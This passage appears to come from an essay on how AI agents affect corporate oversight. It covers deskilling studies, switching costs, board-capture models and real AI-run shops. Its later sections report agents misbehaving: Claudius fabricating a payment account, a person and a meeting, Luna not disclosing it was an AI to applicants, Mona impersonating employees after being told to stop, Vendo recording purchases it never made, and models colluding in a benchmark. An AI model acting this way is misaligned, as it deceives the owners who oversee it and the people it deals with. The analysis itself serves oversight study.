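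The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, a company that has weeks to take over from its agents can be encouraged, but much less so one that has only hours. The Norwegian trial also used a different measure, and some of its inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

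Randomised trials in 2026 tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In one of them, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant didn't finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz minutes later, compared with 67% for those who worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise an AI's code. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

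Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used AI solved 57% and the others 74%. That experiment probably exaggerated the effect, because its rules for excluding weak participants removed more of them from the group without AI. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The 61% who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these two groups may partly reflect differences that existed before the experiment.

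Other studies have similar findings and caveats. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern didn't appear among users on the rosters of elite programming competitions, who may have used AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better at a game with AI help but not reliably better once it was gone. They still rated their unaided performance more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. An executive who asks staff whether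 they could manage without the agents may therefore get an optimistic answer.

None of these studies involved executives. They tested short tasks with right answers, such as spotting a polyp or solving a fraction problem, whereas leaving Brazil takes months of negotiation and judgement. The AI sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted 10 to 15 minutes, too short to show what happens over a thirty-year career. A chief executive may also never have had the skills that agents would replace, because other people bought the steel for her before agents did.

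Bainbridge's point about current knowledge probably applies best to AI agents, because it holds even if nobody loses any skill. A purchasing manager could be as skilled as ever and still not know which deliveries are late or what the agents have promised to whom. The research on learning matters more for junior staff. If agents do the work that buyers used to learn from, the company will eventually have no experienced buyers.

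### What the right to dismiss an agent is worth

A company with capable staff also needs to be able to afford to remove an agent. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) offers a way to think about this, starting from the fact that no contract covers every situation. In its theory, the owner of an asset decides what happens in the situations the contract leaves out, a power economists call residual control rights. If a publisher suddenly needs an extra print run that its contract doesn't mention, a printer that owns the press can refuse or demand a high price. If the publisher owns the press, it can order the extra copies.

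When a company uses a commercial AI model, it may own its records and procedures, but the supplier owns the model. Unless the contract says otherwise, the supplier decides when to update the model, what the update changes and when to withdraw it. The company's main protection is its right to leave, which becomes harder to use as the company reorganizes its work around the agent.

Suppose the appliance maker pays $1 million a year for purchasing agents, and the best alternative would do equally good work for $1.2 million. At first, switching would cost little. Three years later, the experienced buyers have left, the supplier records are in a format that only the agents use, and other departments have built their routines around the agents' output.

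| | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Annual price of the agents | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Annual cost of the alternative | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| One-off cost of switching | $0.3m | $4.0m |
| Annual price above which leaving pays off within three years | $1.3m | $2.5m |

The company has the same right to dismiss the agents in both columns. At the start, the supplier would lose the contract if it raised the price by more than 30%. Three years later, the supplier could more than double the price, or let the value of the agents' work fall by about $1.5 million a year, before it made sense for the company to leave.

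The supplier might not exploit this, because it competes for new customers who would hear about it. A long contract can also fix the price. It's much harder for a contract to fix how a model behaves, since a new version could cost the same but rank a customer's own suppliers differently. A supplier that retires a model for ordinary business reasons still forces its customers to pay to switch at a time they didn't choose.

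A company that runs a model on its own computers, with the right to keep using it, avoids much of this. But Grossman and Hart's theory implies that the supplier would then have less reason to adapt the model to the company's business, because whoever holds the residual rights has more reason to invest in the relationship and the other side has less. A cheaper measure is to keep records in a format that other software and people can read. If that halved the switching cost in the table to $2 million, the company could afford to leave once the price passed about $1.9 million.

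### Why software may be easier to replace than a chief executive

Companies already depend on people who are hard to replace. To replace a chief executive, a board has to find a successor, negotiate severance and reassure investors. It can't try out the successor first. The departing executive may have allies among the directors and may know things that nobody wrote down.

Replacing an agent can be much simpler than replacing a human manager. The company can pause the agent for an afternoon and keep a record of everything it did. It can test a rival agent on the last thousand purchasing decisions to see which ones the rival would have made differently, then run both agents side by side before switching. If the new agent performs poorly, the company may be able to bring back the old one. When an agent has a narrow job and more than one possible supplier, delegation could leave a board better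 able to reverse its decisions than it was with human managers.

That advantage shrinks as agents take over more of the company. When a chief executive leaves, thousands of employees keep working, and a stand-in can often run the business for months. If agents have replaced the employees too, stopping them all is more like losing the chief executive and most of the staff on the same day. A saved copy of the software doesn't bring back staff or repair a supplier relationship, and as Knight found, an old version may not work safely in a system that has since changed. Customers usually can't copy a model that the supplier hosts. Keeping a second supplier's agents in partial use would help with most of these problems, unless both suppliers rely on the same model.

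### Rehearsing a manual takeover

The most direct way to find out whether a company can run without its agents is to try it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

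The appliance maker's agents make 400 decisions a day. If a person needs 15 minutes to make each one from scratch, running the operation by hand for a day takes 13 people. Rehearsing this four times a year would take 52 person-days, or $26,000 at $500 each. If the decisions involve $1 million a day and people do 2% worse than the agents, the rehearsals cost another $80,000, for a total of $106,000 a year. Suppose practice would shorten the disruption after a serious failure from 20 working days to five, and each day of disruption costs $100,000. The company would save $1.5 million per failure, so the rehearsals would pay for themselves if it expected a failure at least once every 14 years.

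The company can afford this only because the 13 people already have other jobs there. Employing them just in case, at $80,000 a year each, would cost about $1.1 million a year, which would be justified only if the company expected a serious failure roughly every 16 months. Most companies would reasonably refuse, but they could instead decide in advance which work can wait. If 40 of the 400 daily decisions are enough to keep the factory open, two people can make them.

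Rehearsals can also go wrong. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using test data. When trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices automatically, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, didn't broadly consider whether its other controls would stop erroneous orders.

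A rehearsal can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended that people practise general ways of solving problems, not just set responses. Bainbridge also expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would otherwise get so little practice. For the appliance maker, a useful exercise would start without warning and give staff only the records they could read if the agents were off. The board could ask how long somebody with the authority to stop the agents took to do so, and how many of the 40 essential decisions people made that day.

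## What the board can see when managers rely on AI

If the appliance maker's directors ask how a rehearsal went, managers will answer. Directors also get most of what they know about sales, suppliers and rivals from managers. Many outside directors have a full-time job elsewhere and learn about the company mainly from the papers they get before each meeting. When the chief executive and her staff rely on AI agents to understand the business, the agents inform the managers, who inform the board.

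### How managers capture a board

Managerial capture happens when a board depends on the managers it oversees for information, its agenda or goodwill, and so stops checking them. It can happen without bribery, and even when no director is lazy.

*Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2003) explains why directors have little incentive to bargain hard over a chief executive's pay. Directors usually want to keep their seats, which at the 200 largest US companies paid an average of $152,626 in 2001 and brought prestige and useful contacts. Shareholders elect them, but typically from a single list that management proposes, and the chief executive has a good deal of influence over that list. A director who haggles over the chief executive's pay risks losing the seat and gains almost nothing, because most directors own few shares.

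Directors also have little time, so they rely on pay data from human resources staff, who work for the chief executive, and from consultants those staff usually hire. The consultants argue that pay should reflect performance when profits are good, but point to what other chief executives earn when profits are bad.

Bebchuk and Fried cite studies in which chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20% to 40% more. They also describe Jill Barad's resignation under pressure as head of the toy company Mattel. Her contract included a termination payment of $26.4 million. The directors added $3.3 million in cash and forgave a $4.2 million loan, neither of which the contract required. Weisbach (2007), in *Optimal Executive Compensation versus Managerial Power*, found much of their evidence fairly persuasive but was unsure how well reforms would work in practice.

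Rules on independence exclude directors with financial or family ties to management, but not those with social ties. In *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, Tung (2011) describes research by Hwang and Kim on the 100 largest US companies. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two things, such as a university, military service or home region. Formal independence alone had no statistically significant effect on the chief executive's pay. When most directors were both formally independent and free of social ties, the chief executive earned about $3.3 million less. Average pay in the sample was $12.8 million.

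Pay should be one of the easier things for a board to check, because it is a number that directors can compare with pay at other companies. They have much less to compare a strategy with.

### Why a strict board may hear less

A tougher, more independent board, the obvious remedy, may get less information from the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) model a chief executive who knows which set of projects is worth considering. Directors have time to investigate only one set. If she tells them which, they can add their own expertise and give her better advice. The same information helps them overrule her, which she dislikes because she values control and wants a somewhat different project from the one best for shareholders.

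In the model, board independence, I, runs from 0 to 1. The probability that directors take the decision away from the manager is I(σ² + g²) if she shares what she knows and Ig² if she doesn't, where g is the gap between her favourite project and the shareholders', and σ² is the uncertainty that would remain after the board's advice. Sharing therefore raises her risk of losing control by Iσ². This added risk grows with the board's independence, and above some level of independence she may tell the board nothing.

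Shareholders can respond by electing a board just friendly enough for the CEO to confide in. They can also elect a fully independent board and accept that she won't confide in it, but this makes sense only if directors have a reasonable chance of finding out what they need without her. Adams and Ferreira also consider separate boards for management and supervision, as found in several European countries. If one board advises and the other monitors, the CEO can speak freely to the advisers.

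Evidence from the United States supports the idea that strictness works only when directors can get information. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) compared companies that new rules forced to appoint more independent directors with companies that already complied, from 2000 to 2005. They judged how hard a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts differed and how inaccurate those forecasts were. Tung reports the changes associated with a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors.

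| | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Across all companies, the effects roughly cancelled out. Tung warns that analysts' difficulties are only a rough guide to directors' difficulties, because directors have much better access. Tung also warns that managers can influence how predictable their company looks.

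AI could move a company in either direction on this scale. It makes long documents less work to read, which should help outsiders. But if agents make the decisions and nobody on staff can explain them, a director who asks a manager a good question may learn very little.

### When the chief executive can ask AI instead

Ferreira and Li extend this research to AI in what they describe as the first formal analysis of AI's effect on boards. In their model, a chief executive puts effort into finding a deal, then assesses it. Without AI, her assessment is right half the time. She checks it, and only she learns whether it is right. If it's wrong, she can ask the board, ask AI, or present it anyway.

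A manager who can't assess a deal herself can ask the board or use AI. The board succeeds with probability 1 − η, where η reflects the routine work that directors neglect while they help her. AI has a lower probability of success, κ. She gets a bonus, w, if the deal succeeds. But asking the board reveals that she needed help, and with probability π the board replaces her with somebody who will probably be better. She then loses B, the private benefit of staying in her job. Shareholders set π, the intensity of monitoring, when they decide how independent the board will be.

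Nobody sees her ask AI, so doing that doesn't endanger her job. She will go to the board only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

The left side is what she expects from asking the board, and the right side is what she expects from asking AI. This means π can't exceed (1 − η − κ)w/B. As κ rises, the board's advice has less of an advantage over AI's, so she will accept less risk of dismissal to get it. If shareholders want her to keep asking the board, they have to make it less likely to fire her. Ferreira and Li call this case "AI as a coworker" because the AI solves problems she can't.

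AI can also make the manager better at solving problems herself, so she needs help less often. Her effort also produces results more reliably, so the company can motivate her with a smaller bonus. But with a smaller bonus, she gains less from the board's better advice, so shareholders again have to reduce the threat of dismissal.

Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with a board that succeeds 60% of the time, a coworker AI that succeeds 20% of the time, and a tool that multiplies the board's knowledge by 1.5. Their formulas give the following results.

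| | No AI | Coworker | Tool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring intensity (π) | 50% | 28% | 38% | 23% |
| Chance that she asks the board | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that the board replaces her | 25% | 14% | 13% | 8% |
| Bonus | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Company's expected profit | 1.565 | 1.563 | 1.704 | 1.700 |

Shareholders lose when the AI is a coworker, because the board keeps weak chief executives it could have replaced, but they gain when it is a tool, because the chief executive does better work for less pay. She gains in neither case, since her lower pay exactly cancels out her greater job security.

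With these numbers, the coworker lowers profit by about 0.1% and the tool raises it by about 9%. Ferreira and Li chose the numbers to draw charts, not to match real companies, so the sizes of these changes mean little. The example still illustrates that a board can lose more than half of its monitoring while shareholders get richer, and directors who watch only profit wouldn't notice a problem.

In the coworker column, the manager asks the board as often as before because shareholders have weakened monitoring enough to keep her asking. Merely having the option to ask AI causes this change, so a company couldn't detect it by counting how often she asks AI.

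Real executives may also be worse than the one in the model at recognising when they need help. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, were right less often and felt more confident.

### If directors use AI too

AI can improve the board's advice, which gives the chief executive more reason to ask for it. This usually restores some monitoring, but not all. Suppose AI raises the directors' success rate from 60% to 80%, the same 20 points that the AI coworker offers her. With both kinds of AI available to her, monitoring rises from 23% to 34%, still below the original 50%. The board's lead over AI is back to 60 points, but that lead is worth less to her because her bonus is smaller than before AI. Getting monitoring back to 50% would require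 the directors to have a success rate of 108%, which is impossible.

The board can recover fully only if AI improves directors' advice much more than it improves what the chief executive can do without them. In a blog post for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Ferreira says this is unlikely because chief executives use AI daily for strategy and assessing deals, while most independent directors work part-time.

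### Which assumptions would change the result

The model limits severance pay, which Ferreira and Li defend by citing US tax penalties on large payments and objections from the firms that advise shareholders on voting. Without a limit, the company could promise the chief executive enough money that she had little to fear from asking. The toughest possible board would then be best whenever replacing a weak chief executive was worth more than her private benefit from the job. A company that dislikes friendly boards could therefore consider more generous severance, although Bebchuk and Fried would worry about who negotiates it.

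The assumption that the board gives better advice than AI is less secure. In the example, the manager stops asking the board for advice once AI can solve more than 60% of the problems she can't solve herself. Ferreira and Li set this case aside, but it may become common, especially for questions of analysis. A friendly board would then have no advantage, because she wouldn't confide in it. Shareholders might do better with a strict board that focuses on monitoring, as in the European two-board system, but only if directors have their own sources of information.

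If AI can find deals without the manager, the company at first has to pay her larger bonuses to keep her looking for them herself, and monitoring can rise too. Once AI is good enough at finding deals, paying her to look is no longer worthwhile, and both her bonus and the monitoring fall to their minimum.

### Board, chief executive and agent

Ferreira and Li consider an AI that gives advice and has no aims of its own. An agent that also carries out decisions adds another layer of delegation below the chief executive. She may gain freedom from her directors while losing control to the agent, in which case the board would question her less and she would be less able to answer the questions it did ask.

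In the worked example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the chief executive with the stronger agent was informed enough to decide for herself only 14.5% of the time. If the agent made 100 bad proposals, she would recognise about 14 of them. The other 86 would reach the board with her endorsement, which would look the same as one based on weeks of study. If directors successfully challenged a tenth of those, they would stop about nine.

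Dismissal is the board's strongest power, but it influences only people who want to keep their jobs. If the directors fire the chief executive over a strategy for Brazil that an AI agent recommended, the agent stays. Her successor will know the company less well and will probably rely on the agent more, so the directors may get much the same strategy again. To change it, they would need to change the agent's goal, data or supplier, which they may regard as technical matters for management.

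An AI agent could be more candid with the board than the chief executive, who may hide her failures to keep her job. Unless training has given the agent a similar motive, it loses nothing by telling directors that its forecast was wrong or that she ignored its warning. Directors could question it without her in the room. But its candor depends heavily on who writes its instructions, because an agent that management has told to present results positively will probably do so for the board as well.

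### When one system writes the strategy and the board papers

Directors usually learn about a strategy from a board paper that sets out the plan, its risks and the alternatives. If the AI system that devised the plan also writes the paper, directors can judge whether the plan is clear and consistent, but they can learn little about whether it rests on a mistake.

Suppose that 20% of the plans that reach the appliance maker's board are bad, and that a separate reviewer objects to 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. A reviewer that shares the planner's mistaken belief would treat a plan based on that belief as a good one, and so would object only 10% of the time.

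| Bad plans based on a mistake that the reviewer shares | Bad plans the reviewer objects to | Chance that a plan it approves is bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 5% |
| Half | 45% | 13% |
| All | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, directors learn nothing from a favourable review, because the chance that the plan is bad is still 20%, the same as before the review. All three reviews could be equally long and well written, and each could list many risks.

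If a director then asks a chatbot to summarise the paper, the chatbot might spot a contradiction, but it can't restore an alternative that the paper left out.

### How much directors use and know about AI

Directors took up AI quickly in 2025 and 2026. In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*. About 30% had used it to summarise board papers. In a larger survey by the accounting firm PwC, 35% of directors said their boards used AI in overseeing the company, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025). PwC's figure for 2026 was 40%.

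The 82% and 40% figures are probably compatible. A director who asks a chatbot to explain an accounting term has used AI for board work, but might not say that the board uses AI for oversight.

Companies often don't know how their directors use AI. Cooper and Morrison (2026) report in *How boards are using AI today* that most respondents to a Deloitte survey were unsure whether their directors used advanced technology tools. In the same survey, 51% of companies had no AI policy or guidance specific to the board, and only 8% had set expectations for checking AI output.

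Directors' knowledge of AI seems to lag behind their use of it. Only 15% of directors surveyed for Corporate Board Member's *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom* felt well informed about AI's risks and opportunities. Half used AI to prepare for meetings, but only 13% used it for more advanced purposes such as predictive analysis or monitoring risks as they develop. EY's *How boards can lead in a world remade by AI* notes that directors rarely have direct experience of AI from their own careers. Between January and November 2025, only 12% of the 100 largest US companies disclosed that directors had received education or training on AI, although others may have trained theirs without disclosing it.

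In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 99% of executives thought that the board should use AI for oversight, and 41% rated their board as good or excellent. So far, directors appear to use AI mostly to get through the material that management sends them, which saves time but leaves management in control of what the board sees.

### Reading the agents' logs

Direct access to the agents' records would let directors bypass management. At 400 decisions a day, the appliance maker's agents make about 100,000 a year, so the directors can't read them all. They could choose a random sample to read, along with a few whole categories, such as every payment above a limit or every time a manager overruled an agent. Software that the agents can't alter should keep the log. A record that an agent changed a price is better evidence than the agent's explanation of why it did so.

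Ferreira and Li consider a board that sometimes finds out about a deal, and whether the chief executive can assess it, without her telling them. They find that this doesn't change the best level of monitoring, because in their model directors who discover early that she can't assess the deal also help her to do so. She ends up in the same position as if she had asked for help.

Logs that reveal afterwards that she asked AI would work differently and could help a lot, judging by Ferreira and Li's formulas, although the two don't model such logs. If the board always found out, asking AI would carry the same risk of dismissal as asking directors, and she would get worse advice. In the coworker column of the earlier table, monitoring could go back up from 28% to 50%.

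This would be hard to do in practice. A chief executive could use a private account on her own phone, and good chief executives use AI too, so the log would have to show which entries were requests for rescue and which were ordinary work. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, she might also stop asking candid questions on any system the board can read. It seems wiser to give directors the records of agents that act for the company, but not her private drafts.

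### A separate adviser for the board

Directors could also have their own AI adviser. Diligent, which sells software to boards, advertised early access to an "AI Board Member" alongside its newsletter article *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight* (Schindlinger, 2026). Such a system could compare this quarter's forecasts with last year's, or list the questions that a board paper leaves unanswered.

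Experience with pay consultants is a reason not to let management hire the board's AI adviser. If management buys the adviser, writes its instructions and decides which files it can read, the directors' second opinion depends on the same people as the first. The board needs its own budget and contract for the adviser, and the adviser needs data that hasn't passed through the strategy department.

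The board's AI adviser may also run on the same model as the agents it assesses. Directors mostly use a few products. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 58% used ChatGPT and 53% used Microsoft Copilot. OnBoard sells board software, and its survey doesn't measure whether these tools make the same mistakes as company agents. Buying the adviser from another supplier should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, because different models often give the same business advice.

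The company can test whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose it gives both systems 100 of its past decisions that turned out badly, with only the information available at the time, and each system approves 20 of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would approve the same decision about four times. If they did so 15 times, the second system would add little. The company needs to use decisions the public never heard about, because a model may have learned from its training data how a famous failure ended.

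### Outside audit and other independent evidence

Auditors can compare the agents' figures with evidence from outside the company, such as bank statements and suppliers' confirmations. They can also reach the board without going through the chief executive, because US rules require listed companies' audit committees to consist only of independent directors. EY recommends outside assessments to test AI for unintended behaviour, though accounting firms like EY can sell such assessments.

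An audit is much better at establishing that the company sold 40,000 ovens in Brazil than at judging whether it should have entered that market. It also comes late, perhaps a year after a decision. If the auditors use AI to choose which transactions to examine, the board should ask whether that AI runs on the same model as the company's agents.

Some independent evidence is easy to get. Before a vote on expanding in Brazil, two directors could each call three retailers, chosen from a trade directory instead of the agents' customer list, and ask how the ovens are selling and how many come back. Six calls are too few to confirm or refute a forecast, but they could reveal a problem that doesn't appear in any report based on the agents' data.

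## Businesses run by AI agents, and what their human owners still decided

The appliance maker is invented, but AI agents already run a few real businesses, all of them much smaller. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents by putting them in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café. The startup's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, gives its aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". These businesses therefore show which decisions people kept even when they were trying to keep very few.

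### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack.

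Claudius, the AI agent that ran the shop, had less power than its instructions implied. Its e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails, and Andon Labs secretly posed as the wholesalers. Andon Labs staff also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. People therefore handled every order, and they could have stopped Claudius from buying a large batch of metal cubes, which it then priced below what it had paid. The shop's value fell most sharply after that.

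The shop also lost money through more ordinary mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from the fridge next to it. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but began offering them again within days.

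Claudius's reports were also unreliable. For a time, it told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. It described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its internal notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. An owner who supervised the shop through those notes could have discovered that the meeting was invented only by asking the security team.

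### An AI chief executive over an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius now ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers online and collect customers' money before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything.

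Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets, received Claudius's reports and had the right to approve all financial decisions. This formally separated the agent that made proposals from the agent that approved them, much as Fama and Jensen recommend.

Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave away revenue too. Anthropic concludes that the business may have made money in spite of its chief executive. On some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same model, and Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

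Cash's figures contained mistakes. In one message, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. An error of $64 hardly matters in a snack business, but a reader who trusted the agent's arithmetic would have missed it. In another message, Cash celebrated business "across 4 continents", when the machines were on two.

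Anthropic's requirement that Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so better management doesn't explain all of the improvement.

People still had to step in to correct the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for 400 pounds of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius began negotiating to hire a customer as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and an employee had to point out that it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, then suggested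 changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for an election and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to take the post back and give it to Cash, as they had planned.

The onion contract is the most instructive of these cases. The formal check was a second agent with the power to refuse, and it approved the idea. An employee who happened to know about an obscure law then stopped it.

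Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away all its stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Their only conditions were that Luna spend less than the $100,000 and turn a profit, according to SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026). The founders didn't expect the shop to make much money.

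Luna, an AI agent running a store in San Francisco, decided what kind of shop to open, designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It failed to schedule any staff for opening day. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes empty front windows, no price tags and many candles.

Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports that Luna told applicants it was an AI if they asked, but didn't always volunteer this. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' own account, adds that Luna didn't mention it when it judged that doing so would make hiring harder. The employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees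 their pay. The owners therefore kept the shop's two longest commitments, the lease and the employment contracts.

The shop's own website, now archived, describes Andon Market as "AI-owned" and Luna as "Owner", although Andon Labs provided the money and signed the lease. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, states that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported it to "the Board". The post also states that Luna can "technically" fire employees.

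A dismissal in August tested that claim. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had given the employee only warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

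People approved and carried out the firing, and did much to initiate it, although headlines credited the agent. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. What happened in August doesn't fit what he had told a Fortune conference two months earlier, that the company's agents were running businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

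Luna's financial forecast was also wrong. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By mid-September, five months after the opening, the $100,000 was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a visiting SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot.

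The loss is probably larger than $40,000. Two full-time employees at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months, and stock cost about $15,000, according to early reports. That comes to about $50,000 before rent, and sales were slow, at about $2,000 in the early weeks. The $60,000 therefore probably leaves out some costs that Andon Labs pays.

The SFGate reporter also wrote that people had to "rubber stamp" every decision Luna made, which contradicts Luna's post from April. Andon Labs may have tightened its control over the summer, or one of the accounts may be exaggerated. Luna's authority in the shop was looser than either account suggests. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also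 repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

### When agents didn't do as people asked

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona orders the supplies. Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, and the baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* also describes a more serious incident, in which Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again in another colleague's name.

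Mona may have forgotten the instruction, as Luna forgot its attendance policy, or it may have interpreted the instruction as applying only to the first colleague. Telling it to stop wasn't enough, but requiring a person to approve its messages to officials before they were sent would have worked in either case.

About 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested another agent, Vendo, before the conference by asking it to buy supplies for attendees. One of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. This was probably less worrying than it sounds, because the request came from a customer, and an agent that shut down whenever a customer told it to would be easy to sabotage. Refusing a shutdown order from Andon Labs would have been much more worrying. Vendo also rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior Fortune staff.

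Vendo's records are a clearer problem for an owner. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time, so an owner who looked only at the outcome would not have known the records were false.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days'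 payments. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times the best of these results.

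In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can e-mail one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed on a busy street. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure isn't comparable with the $63,000, because the rivals share customers.

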